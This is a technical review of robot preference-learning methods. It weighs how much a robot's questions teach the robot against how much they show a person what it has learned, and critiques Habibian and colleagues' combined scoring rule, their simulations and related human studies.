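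Without the rescaling, none of this happens. The robot then multiplies the likelihood of each possible next question by the likelihoods of the questions it has already asked. Those earlier likelihoods are the same whichever question it asks next, so it always picks the question most like z*, and k has no effect. Habibian and colleagues recommend a k of at least 3 based on their simulations, but a designer would first have to decide whether to include the rescaling.

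### Do people match, or do they ask why?

The observers in the earlier models try to explain the behaviour they see, such as which goal would make the robot reach in this way or which weights would make the car brake here. The observer in Habibian and colleagues' model compares the robot's question with possible summaries of learned behaviour, without considering why the robot asked it.

A person who did consider this might read the same questions differently. In B, the options differ only in height, so the robot is presumably asking about height. The person would learn little from seeing that both options leave the dishes off the stack, because a robot that chooses questions only for information gain has no reason to avoid such options. In D, the person might conclude that the robot is unsure whether they would give up stacking for height. That would be sensible, because this kind of doubt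 makes D the most informative question.

One could model this observer as expecting the robot to ask questions with high information gain given its belief. The robot would need a fuller representation of its belief than z*, which often leaves out doubts about trade-offs. The observer would also need to know that the robot sometimes asks questions to show what it has learned. Otherwise, they would look for a gap in the robot's knowledge behind every question, even those it asked only to show that there was no gap.

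Most people know nothing about how a robot chooses its questions, so the simpler model may still be closer to what they do. The study by Huang and colleagues slightly supports this. Their observer infers which weights would produce the driving, but it did better when it judged how similar two paths looked than when it compared their rewards, although the overall effect of the closeness measure was not significant (p = 0.07). In the survey that tested the matching model directly, Habibian and colleagues used only questions that the robot had picked as revealing. Both kinds of observer would interpret a question like A in the same way, so distinguishing between them would require questions like B and D.

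Another problem with matching, whatever people think about the robot's motives, is that the model measures doubt only by the variation within each question, not by the variation between questions. Suppose a person with k = 2 sees A and then B. The robot stacks the dishes in both movements of the first question and in neither movement of the second. Most people would probably conclude that it was unsure about stacking. But the stacking distance does not vary within either question, so the average standard deviation is 0. The average of the two means is 0.5. According to the model, the person's best guess is therefore that the robot is certain the dishes belong half-way to the stack.

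It also doesn't account for how features vary together. Question D pairs a low, stacked trajectory with a high, unstacked one. Pairing a high, stacked trajectory with a low, unstacked one would give the same means and standard deviations, and so the same score, even though the person would face a different trade-off.

### A revealing question that may not reveal

Habibian and colleagues give an example of a purely revealing question that fits poorly with their own formula. The robot is unsure how high to carry the dishes. One trajectory in the question starts low and then goes high, and the other does the reverse. They say the person will see that the robot is unsure about height, but that the answer will teach the robot nothing because both trajectories have the same average height.

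The paper defines the feature as the height of the robot's hand but does not say how to turn a changing height into one number. Its explanation suggests that the feature is the average height. Both trajectories would then have an average height of 0.5, so the standard deviation across the question would be 0. Assuming both trajectories stack the dishes, the likelihood at z* = (0, 0.5; 0, 0.5) is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, which is lower than for A or even C. Under the model, the person would conclude that the robot is confident about a medium height, which is the opposite of what the example is meant to show.

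The example does work if the robot measures height twice, once early in the movement and once late, and already knows that the two count equally. The best trajectory is then low throughout for one candidate and high throughout for the other, so each height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the learning summary. The two crossing trajectories have the same means and standard deviations, so the question gets a perfect score of 1. Under either candidate, the two trajectories have equal rewards, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. But question A, in which the arm stays low in one trajectory and high in the other, also gets a perfect score, and the robot learns a good deal about the preferred height from its answer. A robot with both questions on its list would have no reason to ask the one with the crossing trajectories.

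## When do the two aims conflict, and how can they be combined?

Information gain alone gives the robot no reason to choose question A over B, and the revealing score alone gives it no reason to choose A over the crossing trajectories. Each score can settle ties that the other leaves open. Habibian and colleagues add the two together, and their robot asks the question with the highest total:

total = information gain + λ × b_H(z*)

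Here b_H(z*) is the belief the person would have in the robot's true learning summary after seeing the question. The designer sets the trade-off weight λ, which can be zero or higher. At λ = 0 the robot only gathers information. As λ grows without limit, differences in information gain stop mattering, and the robot asks the most revealing question it has. The robot prefers A to B at any λ above 0, and it prefers A to the crossing trajectories at any finite λ. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting at λ = 1, based on their simulations.

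The examples below use the simplest form of b_H(z*), the question's likelihood at z*, which is a number between 0 and 1. In the original dish example the aims don't conflict, because A has both the highest information gain (0.72 bits) and a perfect revealing score. They conflict when the robot is unsure whether the person would give up stacking to have the dishes carried high. The muddled question D then gains 0.89 bits and scores 0.61, while A gains 0.58 bits and scores 1. The robot asks D if λ is below about 0.78 and A if it is above. At λ = 1 it gives up about a third of the information D would gain to avoid looking confused about stacking.

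### Midpoint and spread

In symbols, the midpoint and half-gap of a two-option question are:

μ_Q = (f(ξ₁) + f(ξ₂)) / 2,  σ_Q = |f(ξ₁) − f(ξ₂)| / 2

The squared distance in the revealing score then splits into a part for the midpoint and a part for the spread:

‖μ_Q − μ‖² + ‖σ_Q − σ‖²

Information gain depends only on the difference between the options, so it does not change if both options move the same distance along a feature's scale. Stacking the dishes in both options of B turns it into A, which improves the midpoint without reducing the information gain. Changing the spread, however, does change the information gain. A wide spread makes the person's answer more reliable, so a robot designed to gather information usually favours it. To reveal what it has learned, a robot needs the spread to match its own uncertainty, which means no spread at all for a feature it is sure about.

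Which option gets the high value of which feature affects information gain but not the revealing score. D has the same revealing score as its mirror image, which pairs a high, stacked trajectory with a low, unstacked one. But for the robot that is unsure about giving up stacking, D provides 0.89 bits of information. The mirror image provides only 0.01, because both kinds of person would almost certainly pick its high, stacked trajectory. The robot can therefore choose the more informative pairing without looking any more or less confused.

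The gap between two options limits where their midpoint can be. If two heights differ by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their midpoint has to be 0.5. Since a weighted sum always favours one end of a scale, the means in z* tend to move towards the ends as the robot learns, and questions centred near an end can only have a narrow gap.

The robot is also limited to the questions on its list. In their first in-person study, Habibian and colleagues gave the robot between 100 and 200 random pairs to choose from. A list of this size may contain a question with the right gap but none that also has the right midpoint. If the robot in the original dish example had only B, C and D, then at λ = 1 it would ask B, because B's total is 1.09, compared with 0.91 for C and 0.75 for D. But B has the worst revealing score of the three, and neither of its options stacks the dishes. The robot would switch to C only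 if λ were above about 1.37.

### When the robot is nearly sure

The two aims conflict more as the robot learns. Suppose a fairly reliable person (β = 5) has answered A by choosing low, and the robot is now 95 percent sure that they prefer low. The learning summary is then about (0, 0.05; 0, 0.22). Asking A again would provide 0.17 bits of information (the earlier figure of 0.16 used the unrounded belief), and its revealing score has dropped to 0.75. Question E, which pairs the low, stacked trajectory with a stacked one at height 0.3, would provide only 0.03 bits but has a revealing score of 0.99.

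The robot switches from A to E when the gain in revealing, multiplied by λ, makes up for the loss of information:

λ = (0.170 − 0.026) / (0.985 − 0.754) ≈ 0.62

Most of A's lost score comes from its midpoint, which accounts for 0.20 of the squared distance of 0.28. The robot expects to carry the dishes at an average height of 0.05, but A's midpoint is fixed at 0.5.

If the list also contains questions between A and E, the robot does not jump from one to the other. In the table, one option stays at height 0 while the height of the other varies, and both always involve stacking the dishes.

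| Height of the other option | Information gain (bits) | Revealing score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.51 |
| 0.3 (E) | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 9.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 9.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 9.09 |
| 1 (A) | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 7.71 |

Of these five, the robot picks A at λ = 0.1, the question with a height of 0.5 at λ = 1, and E at λ = 10. The middle choice resembles Habibian and colleagues' example of a question that serves both aims. Both trajectories in that example stack the dishes, but one stays low throughout while the other starts high and comes down. If height means average height, the second trajectory would be somewhere in the middle of the scale.

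The totals at λ = 1 are very close, so small changes in the features or the person's reliability could change the choice. The first row is more worrying because the identical pair, from which the robot can learn nothing, has a higher total than A at λ = 1.

### Do the questions become more revealing over time?

Habibian and colleagues argue that the robot will start with informative questions and move towards purely revealing ones. Their Proposition 1 states this for a person whose preferences stay fixed and who always picks the option with the higher reward. The proof relies on information gain having diminishing returns. From this they conclude that information gain falls to zero, so the robot then chooses between questions using only b_H(z*).

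Diminishing returns do not prove this, because although any particular question becomes less valuable, the robot may always be able to find a new one. In the earlier example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, a person who never made mistakes could tell 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second, and their answer would halve the range of possible speeds. Each further question could halve the remaining range. After 20 answers the robot would know the right speed to within about a hundredth of a millimetre per second, far more precisely than anybody needs, yet the next question would still provide a full bit of information.

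Related work supports the objection. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) describes an earlier result that halving the remaining probability is the optimal way to reduce entropy, even when a fixed share of the answers is wrong. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows that, with a fixed pattern of errors, how much a question reduces entropy depends on that pattern and on how likely the robot thinks each answer is. The history of earlier questions makes no difference. If a person gave the wrong answer 5 percent of the time whatever the options were, a halving question would yield 0.71 bits whether it was the first or the hundredth.

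Information gain does shrink if people make more mistakes when the options are closer together, as in the noisy choice model. Once the robot's belief has narrowed, the remaining candidates predict almost the same answer to every question, so no answer can teach the robot much. In the dish example, A's information gain is 0.72 bits at first, 0.16 after one answer of "low", and 0.01 after two. So the assumption that people always pick the better option is meant to support the proof, but it makes the proposition harder to prove.

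The proposition does hold if λ is above 0 and the list of questions is finite, as it was in Habibian and colleagues' experiments. A finite list can separate the candidates into only a finite number of groups. If the answers are perfectly consistent, each answer that teaches the robot something rules out at least one group, so the robot can learn from only a finite number of answers. After the last of these, every question it asks is worth 0 bits. Such a question can have the highest total only if no other question on the list is more revealing.

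With an unlimited list, the questions may still look more revealing over time, but for a different reason. A person who never makes mistakes can choose between two almost identical options, so the robot can show two movements very close to the behaviour it has learned and still get a full bit of information from the answer.

Even where the proposition holds, the robot may turn to revealing questions before it has finished learning. Suppose the robot that is 95 percent sure can choose only between A and the identical pair. At any λ above about 0.86, it shows the low, stacked trajectory twice. The answer leaves its belief unchanged, so it keeps showing the same pair and never asks A, which could settle the remaining doubt. A designer could prevent this by lowering λ or by removing questions that would give the robot almost no information.

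### A robot that is sure but wrong

Habibian and colleagues want a robot to keep asking questions that show what it has learned even when it is confident, because it may still be wrong. If it has learned to carry the dishes high, both options in its question will show it carrying them high, and a person who wants them low will notice the mistake.

The person may not be able to correct the robot by answering its questions. Suppose they prefer low but carelessly answer "high" to A twice. With β = 5, the robot now believes they prefer high, at odds of about 400 to 1. Two correct answers to A would bring the odds back to even. But if the robot shows two stacked trajectories at heights of 1 and 0.9, each correct answer shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.35, so it would take 20 correct answers to bring them back to even. If the options are identical, answering won't change the odds at all.

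The rule doesn't account for this, because the robot calculates information gain from its own mistaken belief, which gives only about 0.01 bits for asking A again. The person needs some other way to object, such as answering "neither of these" or correcting the movement by hand. The robot would also need a model of what such a response implies about θ, because the noisy choice model covers only choices among the options.

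### Adding bits to a belief

The two terms in the combined rule have different units. Information gain is measured in bits, while b_H(z*) is a probability density over possible learning summaries, or a likelihood if the designer leaves out the rescaling. The right value of λ therefore depends on details unrelated to how much the designer cares about either aim. If the robot calculated entropy with natural logarithms, as many programs do, the switch from A to E would happen at λ = 0.43 instead of 0.62.

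Rescaling the belief makes a bigger difference. With two features, and ignoring the edges of the scales, the highest possible density is (k/π)², where k is the number of questions the person remembers. This is about 0.1 for k = 1 and about 10 for k = 10, so increasing k from 1 to 10 can make revealing count for a hundred times as much at the same λ. If the designer instead spreads the belief over a list of a thousand possible summaries, the probability of any one may be around a thousandth, and at λ = 1 the robot would ask almost purely informative questions. The recommended λ of 1 is a reasonable starting point for Habibian and colleagues' features and program, but a designer with a different system should check which questions it produces.

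The balance also changes as the robot learns. Information gain falls as the robot becomes more certain, but the revealing score does not, so a fixed λ gives revealing more and more influence. The designer may want this, but it also causes the robot with only two questions to stop learning too early.

### Other ways to combine the aims

Habibian and colleagues do not compare the weighted sum with other ways of combining the two scores. The alternatives below are untested suggestions, illustrated with the dish example.

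The most cautious way to combine the aims is to use how revealing a question is only as a tie-breaker. The robot finds the questions whose information gain is within, say, 5 percent of the highest and asks the most revealing of them. It would choose A over B without needing a λ, and would learn almost as fast. But it would still ask D when unsure about giving up stacking, because it would avoid a misleading question only when another question is nearly as informative.

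A designer could also set a minimum information gain and have the robot ask the most revealing question that meets it. With a minimum of 0.05 bits, the robot that is 95 percent sure would pair the low trajectory with one at a height of about 0.43. The minimum is easier to interpret than λ because it sets how much information each question must gain. It is similar to the cost that Bıyık and colleagues subtract from information gain. It would also rule out identical pairs. When no question meets the minimum, the robot could stop asking and show what it has learned.

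Or the robot could divide each question's information gain by the highest gain on the list, so that the most informative question always scores 1. The choice between bits and natural logarithms would then make no difference, and showing what the robot has learned would not come to dominate its choice of question as it becomes more certain. But the robot would no longer shift automatically towards questions that show what it has learned, and it might keep asking about differences too small to matter.

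The designer could look at the Pareto front before choosing a weight. This is the set of questions that no other question beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. A weighted sum can miss some of these. Suppose the robot that is 95 percent sure can ask A, E or a question with two stacked trajectories at heights 0.2 and 0.8. The new question provides 0.09 bits and scores 0.81, so it is more revealing than A and more informative than E. But the robot won't choose it at any λ, because either A or E always has a higher total.

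Finally, the robot could alternate between the two types of question. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a revealing question can vary several features, whereas a question meant to gather information should vary only one. If they are right, separate questions may suit people better than a compromise between the two. Alternating would also avoid adding the two scores. But unless the robot said which type of question it was asking, the person would not know, and might still draw the wrong conclusion from the questions meant to gather information.

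### Options that get visibly better

Another approach is to ask questions whose options improve as the robot learns. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called CMA-ES-IG, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. With this method, the person ranks several movements instead of picking one.

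CMA-ES-IG builds on CMA-ES, a standard search technique that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the features of possible movements. CMA-ES draws a few movements from the distribution, asks the person to rank them, and shifts the distribution towards the ones ranked highest. The options improve from one round to the next, but they are often too similar to tell apart. CMA-ES-IG instead draws many movements from the same distribution, sorts them into clusters, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The options therefore still improve over the rounds but are clearly different from each other.

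The search determines which region the options come from, and the clustering spreads them out within it, so there is no λ. The stated aim of the 2024 version is to pick the most informative set from the sample, with the clustering as a quick approximation. The 2026 version simply uses the clusters. Despite the "IG" in the name, the robot doesn't calculate information gain when it chooses the options in either version.

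Dennler and colleagues explain why people may see no progress when a robot maximises information gain. The robot looks for options that have equal reward under its current best estimate of θ but are as far apart as possible. In their simulations the features lie inside a ball centred on zero, so the pairs that are furthest apart lie on opposite sides of the centre and have a midpoint of zero. With a linear reward, the average reward of two options is θ multiplied by their midpoint, so here it is zero however much the robot has learned. A and B tie because the midpoint is free to vary in the same way.

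They tested the methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four movements 30 times. The table gives averages over the 30 rounds. Alignment measures how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true weights, and quality is the average reward of the options shown. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Quality, information gain | Quality, CMA-ES-IG |
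|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

With four or eight features, showing better options reduced learning by a small but statistically significant amount. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG did better on both measures. With 32 features, it also produced a question in about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for information gain. A household task described by a handful of features would be closer to the four- and eight-feature cases, where the two aims still conflict.

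The 2026 paper also compares the methods on four simulated robot tasks with four features each, and reports that CMA-ES-IG's alignment was never more than 0.03 below that of information gain. But for one task, choosing a robot's voice, the main results show a gap of about 0.05, while the appendix gives 0.015.

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then tried CMA-ES-IG, plain CMA-ES and information gain on two robots. They taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger. They rated how much the robot's behaviour had adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, and CMA-ES-IG scored 5.18, compared with 4.48 for information gain (p = 0.009). They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall (p = 0.009). They found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain.

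The sample is small, and the researchers combined the results from the two robots to get enough data. Still, the preference for CMA-ES-IG over information gain was strong, and it came from people using real robots. Participants could press a button at any time to see the behaviour the robot currently ranked best, so those teaching a robot that used information gain could see its progress even if its questions did not show it.

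A person can see that a robot is improving without knowing what it has learned. Participants rated how much the robot had changed, but did not say which of their preferences they thought it had understood. The options in CMA-ES-IG have a mean and a spread, like a learning summary, but the spread comes from the search procedure and may not match the robot's uncertainty about θ. The method has a practical advantage when a neural network has learned the features from data, as in this study, because people can still see that the options are getting better. Habibian and colleagues' approach relies on the person noticing which features vary, and a person can see the height of a dish but not the value of a feature inside a neural network. Dennler and colleagues did not test their method against Habibian and colleagues' combined rule, so it is still unclear which would give a person the more accurate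 picture of the robot.

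## Do combined questions achieve both aims in simulation?

Habibian and colleagues tested the combined rule on simulated users before testing it with real people. In a simulation, the researcher knows each user's true preference weights and exactly what the user believes about the robot. The study simulated 100 users with randomly drawn preferences, and each user answered 20 questions. In one task, a robot arm moved across a table, and the features were the height of its hand, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. The other task was driving, where the features were the car's speed and its distances from obstacles and the middle of the lane.

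The simulations compared four ways of choosing questions: at random, by information gain alone, by the revealing score alone, and by the combined rule with λ = 1 and k = 3. Each question showed two trajectories, and the user could pick one or answer "I don't know".

### The three measures

Human error is the gap between the robot's learning summary, z*, and what the person thinks it is. Habibian and colleagues describe this measure in words, without a formula. One natural version is the distance between z* and the person's best guess. With this version, in the original dish example, a person who had seen only question A would have an error of 0, compared with 0.71 for someone who had seen only D and 1 for someone who had seen only B.

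Regret is the reward the person loses because the robot acts on what it has learned instead of on their true preferences:

regret = E[R(ξ_θ*, θ*) − R(ξ_θ, θ*)]

Here θ* is the person's true weights, ξ_θ is the best trajectory for weights θ, and the average is over the robot's belief about θ. Suppose the person wants the dishes carried low, and carrying them high gives a regret of 0.6. A robot that assigns equal probability to low and high then has an average regret of 0.3, and one that assigns 95 percent to low has an average regret of 0.03.

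The third measure is the share of users who answer "I don't know", which Habibian and colleagues use to judge how difficult the questions are. Lower values are better on all three measures.

### Results for the robot arm

The appendix to the journal version gives the averages for the arm after all 20 questions:

| Questions | Human error | Regret | Share of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
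| Informative | 0.73 | under 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.39 | under 0.01 | 0.33 |

On the first two measures, the combined questions do nearly as well as the better of the two specialized types. Their human error is about half that of informative questions and not significantly different from that of purely revealing ones (p = 0.328). Their regret matches that of informative questions. The simulated person learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no more from revealing questions than from random ones. Habibian and colleagues describe the same pattern for the driving task but do not give final figures.

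The difference in human error is large, while the difference in regret is statistically clear (p < 0.001) but small in practice. In the dish example, a robot about 97 percent sure of the right height would have a regret of 0.02. In a later study with people, Habibian and colleagues counted a robot as ready to deploy once its regret fell below 0.2. The tasks differ, but by that standard the simulated arm had learned enough even from random questions. A harder task would better test whether revealing what the robot has learned reduces how much it learns.

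The final rate of "I don't know" answers is higher for the combined questions than for the informative ones, though not significantly (p = 0.642), so it does not support Habibian and colleagues' description of the combined questions as slightly easier. The standard deviations are what one would expect from a single yes-or-no outcome per user, so these rates seem to describe only the last question, where 0.03 amounts to about three users. Combined questions may still have been easier earlier on.

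There is little reason to expect combined questions to be easier late in learning. Once the robot's remaining candidates nearly agree, they disagree only about pairs with almost equal rewards, so information gain favours those pairs. A confident robot that chooses questions to match its learning summary will also show two similar movements. The purely revealing robot probably had a lower rate because it had learned less and so still had more uncertainty to show.

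### Choosing λ

Habibian and colleagues then varied the trade-off weight for the robot arm, with k fixed at 3:

| λ | Human error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.346 | 0.019 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced human error by about 16 percent and increased regret, though only to 0.008. Raising it further did not improve understanding, and regret rose to the level of the purely revealing robot. A designer who cared a great deal about keeping the person informed could therefore reasonably choose 10. Habibian and colleagues also tried λ = 0.5 and say that the questions were still more revealing than purely informative ones.

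Small differences between these settings may be due to chance. The appendix gives two values for human error at λ = 1 and k = 3, 0.390 and 0.358. If two runs with the same settings can differ by 0.03, the differences between λ = 10, 100 and 1,000 mean very little. Habibian and colleagues say that the combined approach beats purely revealing questions even at λ = 1,000, but the figures are too close to support this (0.346 against 0.37 for human error, and 0.019 against 0.02 for regret).

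λ = 1 may also not be the best choice for another robot. Under Habibian and colleagues' formula for the simulated answers, if all three features ran from 0 to 1, a person would say "I don't know" at least 26 percent of the time, however different the options were. But the rate for random questions was 9 percent, so either the arm's features covered a wider range or the simulated people were more decisive than the formula implies. Either would change the balance between the two scores, and therefore the best λ.

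### How much the person has to remember

With λ fixed at 1, Habibian and colleagues varied the number of recent questions the simulated person took into account. When the person remembered only the last question, human error stayed about the same throughout. With longer memories it ended significantly lower, at 0.358 for k = 3, 0.288 for k = 5, 0.258 for k = 10 and 0.300 for k = 20. (The main text lists a k of 4 where the appendix has 5.)

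In the matching model, the person's best guess is the average of the questions they remember. Some memory helps because a robot with a limited list of questions can often find several whose average is closer to z* than any single question. But a person who remembers all 20 questions also counts the early ones, which the robot asked when it knew much less. This may be why human error rises again at k = 20, although Habibian and colleagues say that the robot can reveal more when the person remembers more.

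They conclude that remembering three questions is enough, and advise designers to start with λ = 1 and a k of at least 3. This advice treats k as a setting, but a designer can choose only how much the robot assumes a person remembers, not how much the person actually remembers. The paper does not make clear whether the robot's assumption changed along with the simulated person's memory. If it stayed at 3, this would be the only way the simulated person differed from the robot's model of them.

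Two mistakes make this part of the paper harder to follow. According to the text, human error approaches the best case of the "Informative" robot when k is at least 3, but that robot had the highest human error of all, so the intended word appears to be "Revealing". The appendix also gives F = 1.09 with p < 0.001 for the overall test of k, but an F of 1.09 would give a p of about 0.36. The F is probably a misprint, since the averages are far apart relative to the spread between users.

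### A simulated person who thinks as the robot expects

The main weakness of the simulations is that the simulated person interprets questions with the same matching model the robot uses to choose them. Low human error therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not that real people would understand the robot. The journal version cautions that the results come from simulated humans, which is partly why Habibian and colleagues ran their studies with people.

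Researchers who work on inverse problems, which involve inferring hidden causes from measurements, use the term "inverse crime" for testing a method on artificial data from the same model that the method uses. The term came with a warning that such tests can be trivial. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) discusses this warning and asks whether they always are.

This result is not entirely trivial, because the robot could have failed to find revealing questions on its list, or the ones it found could have taught it too little. The low regret of the combined questions is useful evidence that the two aims are compatible, because regret does not depend on how the person interprets the questions. But it does depend on how the person answers them, and the simulated users answer according to the same kind of noisy choice model that the robot uses to learn.

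A simulation by Huang and colleagues, whose self-driving car taught passengers its driving style, shows how much the choice of observer matters. They chose a set of examples for each of their models of the passenger, then tested every set on seven simulated passengers, each following a different model. Each passenger learned best from the set made for their own model, which Huang and colleagues say is true by design. Six of the seven learned very little from random examples, although real people had not done significantly worse with them.

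Testing every set of examples on every simulated passenger was still useful, because a set that works for several kinds of observer is a safer choice than one that works perfectly for a single kind. Examples chosen for a passenger who judges how close two paths are on the road worked fairly well for the other simulated passengers too, and a version of that passenger model later did best with real people.

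Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, measured the gap between simulated and real observers directly. They showed people a selection of a computer agent's actions and asked them to predict what it would do in other situations. They chose the selections for two kinds of observer. One works out what the agent is trying to achieve and plans accordingly, while the other assumes that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar situation. The 147 participants predicted either drug treatments in an HIV simulator or moves on a grid of coloured squares. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

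| Task | Simulated observer, right model | Simulated observer, wrong model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 0.67–0.78 | 0.33 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.25 |
| Coloured grid | 0.78–1.00 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.20 |

People did better than guessing but much worse than the simulations with the right model predicted. A good model of the observer still helped in the HIV task, where 78 percent of participants said they looked for similar cases. Those who saw examples chosen for that way of thinking got 45 percent right, compared with 33 percent for the others. In the grid task, people reasoned in different ways, and the choice of examples made no significant difference. If robot questions are similar, the simulated human error of 0.39 is probably too low, even if combined questions are easier to interpret than informative ones.

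### What a fairer simulation would vary

The most useful change would be to keep the robot's matching model and vary the person's. One simulated observer could infer which gap in the robot's knowledge would make a question worth asking. Another could detect when a feature changes from one question to the next. A third could use only what varies within a question, so B would not mislead it. For that observer, informative questions might be much less misleading than the error of 0.73 suggests. If combined questions still produced the lowest error for all of these observers, the result would be better evidence of how they might work with people.

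The simulated person's answers should vary as well. In the current simulations, the person answers the same way whatever they think the robot knows. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes a literal person, who pursues what they want, from a pedagogic one, who acts to teach the robot what they want. A robot infers too much from a person's behaviour if it mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one, and too little if it makes the opposite mistake.

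Question D could cause a related problem. Suppose somebody cares mostly about the dishes being carried high and would normally pick the high, unstacked trajectory. If they infer from the question that the robot has not learned to stack, they might pick the low, stacked one to correct it. The robot would then infer that they care more about stacking than about height. A simulation that included such people could show whether revealing questions help the robot learn by preventing these misunderstandings, a benefit that the current design cannot detect.

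Both tasks also had only three features. Merker and colleagues give their simulated arm eight, four that matter to the person and four distractions, such as the distance to a banana or a soup can. More features make it harder to find a revealing question on a list of random pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that a random pair has a one in five chance of matching the learning summary well enough on any one feature, independently of the others. With three features, one pair in 125 would match on all three, so a list of a few hundred would probably contain one. With eight, the odds would be about one in 390,000. The robot would then have to compose its questions deliberately, or show what it has learned about only a few features at a time.

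Finally, the reward could be non-linear. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* draws each simulated user's reward from a wide family of smooth non-linear functions, so the importance of one outcome can depend on another. It also adds noise to the outcomes and lets some users adapt to the robot over time. With a non-linear reward, information gain would no longer depend only on the difference between the options, so the robot could not always make a question show more of what it has learned without gaining less information. Combined questions might then reduce the robot's learning by more or less than they did here.

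## What do people infer from a robot's questions?

Real people, unlike the simulated ones, may misread a robot's question or not realise that the robot is asking one. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz encountered this problem in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), about a decade before Habibian and colleagues built their model of the observer.

### Questions that people did not recognise

In this pilot study, nine people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise four simple pictures, such as a house or a snowman, each made of two paper shapes placed one above the other. The teacher laid out a pair of shapes and told Simon whether it was, say, a house. Simon then asked seven of the nine teachers about another pair, the one on which its remaining hypotheses differed most. Simon could not speak, so it asked by pointing at the shape to be replaced, looking towards the group of shapes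 that contained the new one, and lighting up its ears in the new shape's colour.

Five of the seven did not understand these gestures as questions. They thought, for example, that Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that its red ears meant it was angry. They gathered only that the robot needed more examples.

| | Number of teachers | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
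| Simon asked, and the teacher understood | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Simon did not ask | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Simon asked, and the teacher did not understand | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

In this small group, questions that people misunderstood were worse than no questions. Of the examples given by teachers who misunderstood the questions, 30 percent taught Simon nothing, compared with 16 percent for teachers who got no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that the teachers who got no questions worked through the combinations systematically. Those who misunderstood may have assumed that Simon was keeping track for them. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the two people who worked out the gestures may simply have been better teachers.

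The teachers also estimated how well Simon had learned each picture. One teacher, who followed all of Simon's suggestions, was correctly confident that it had learned all four perfectly. The other teachers' estimates were unrelated to what Simon had learned, and some thought it had half learned a picture that it knew perfectly. Even the successful teacher became sceptical when Simon stopped asking questions, and he tested it many times. People may therefore not recognise that a robot has finished learning when it stops asking questions.

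### Spoken questions

In a larger study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), Simon could now speak, for example to ask the teacher to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle. Each of 24 people taught it four pictures. Simon asked no questions about the first. For the other three, it asked after every example, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question.

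People judged Simon's accuracy better when it asked questions. Without questions, they overestimated it, and only 6 of the 24 taught the picture completely. With questions, they underestimated it and kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant amount of time. Overestimating is the worse mistake because it leads people to stop too early. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because everyone started with the version that asked no questions, when they had the least practice, and each way of asking always went with the same picture.

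Simon already knew the answers to some of its questions. It could ask for only one new shape at a time, so it sometimes had to go through a pair that would teach it nothing before reaching a useful one. Several teachers noticed this, tested Simon on the pair instead of answering, and found that it knew the answer. One said he could not be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples. When Simon asked only under certain conditions, most of the questions that people declined to answer would have taught it nothing.

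This could be a problem for purely revealing questions, because the robot does not need the answers to those either. Some people might conclude that the robot is wasting their time, or that it does not realize it already knows the answer, instead of seeing the question as a display of what it has learned.

### Which questions seem smart

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) first studied how people ask questions when they are learning. Twelve people watched videos of unfamiliar tasks, then asked the experimenter questions before trying the tasks themselves. They asked roughly 41 questions each, and 82 percent concerned a feature of the task, such as whether it mattered how they gripped a block.

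People often used their hands as well as words. In 20 percent of the questions about features, they acted out one version of what they meant, such as lowering a block without tilting it. In only 6 percent, they acted out several versions, such as different grips, to ask whether the difference mattered. In Habibian and colleagues' model, a robot's question is supposed to convey uncertainty by showing several versions. People may understand this method even if they seldom use it, and these learners had less need for it because they could speak. Still, it does not seem to be how people usually tell somebody what they are unsure about.

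In the second part of the study, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour cola, and Simon asked scripted questions about each skill. For the cereal, it made a movement and asked whether it was right. For the salt, it moved its arm to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration. For the cola, it asked directly about features, such as whether it could pour from different heights, while showing several heights.

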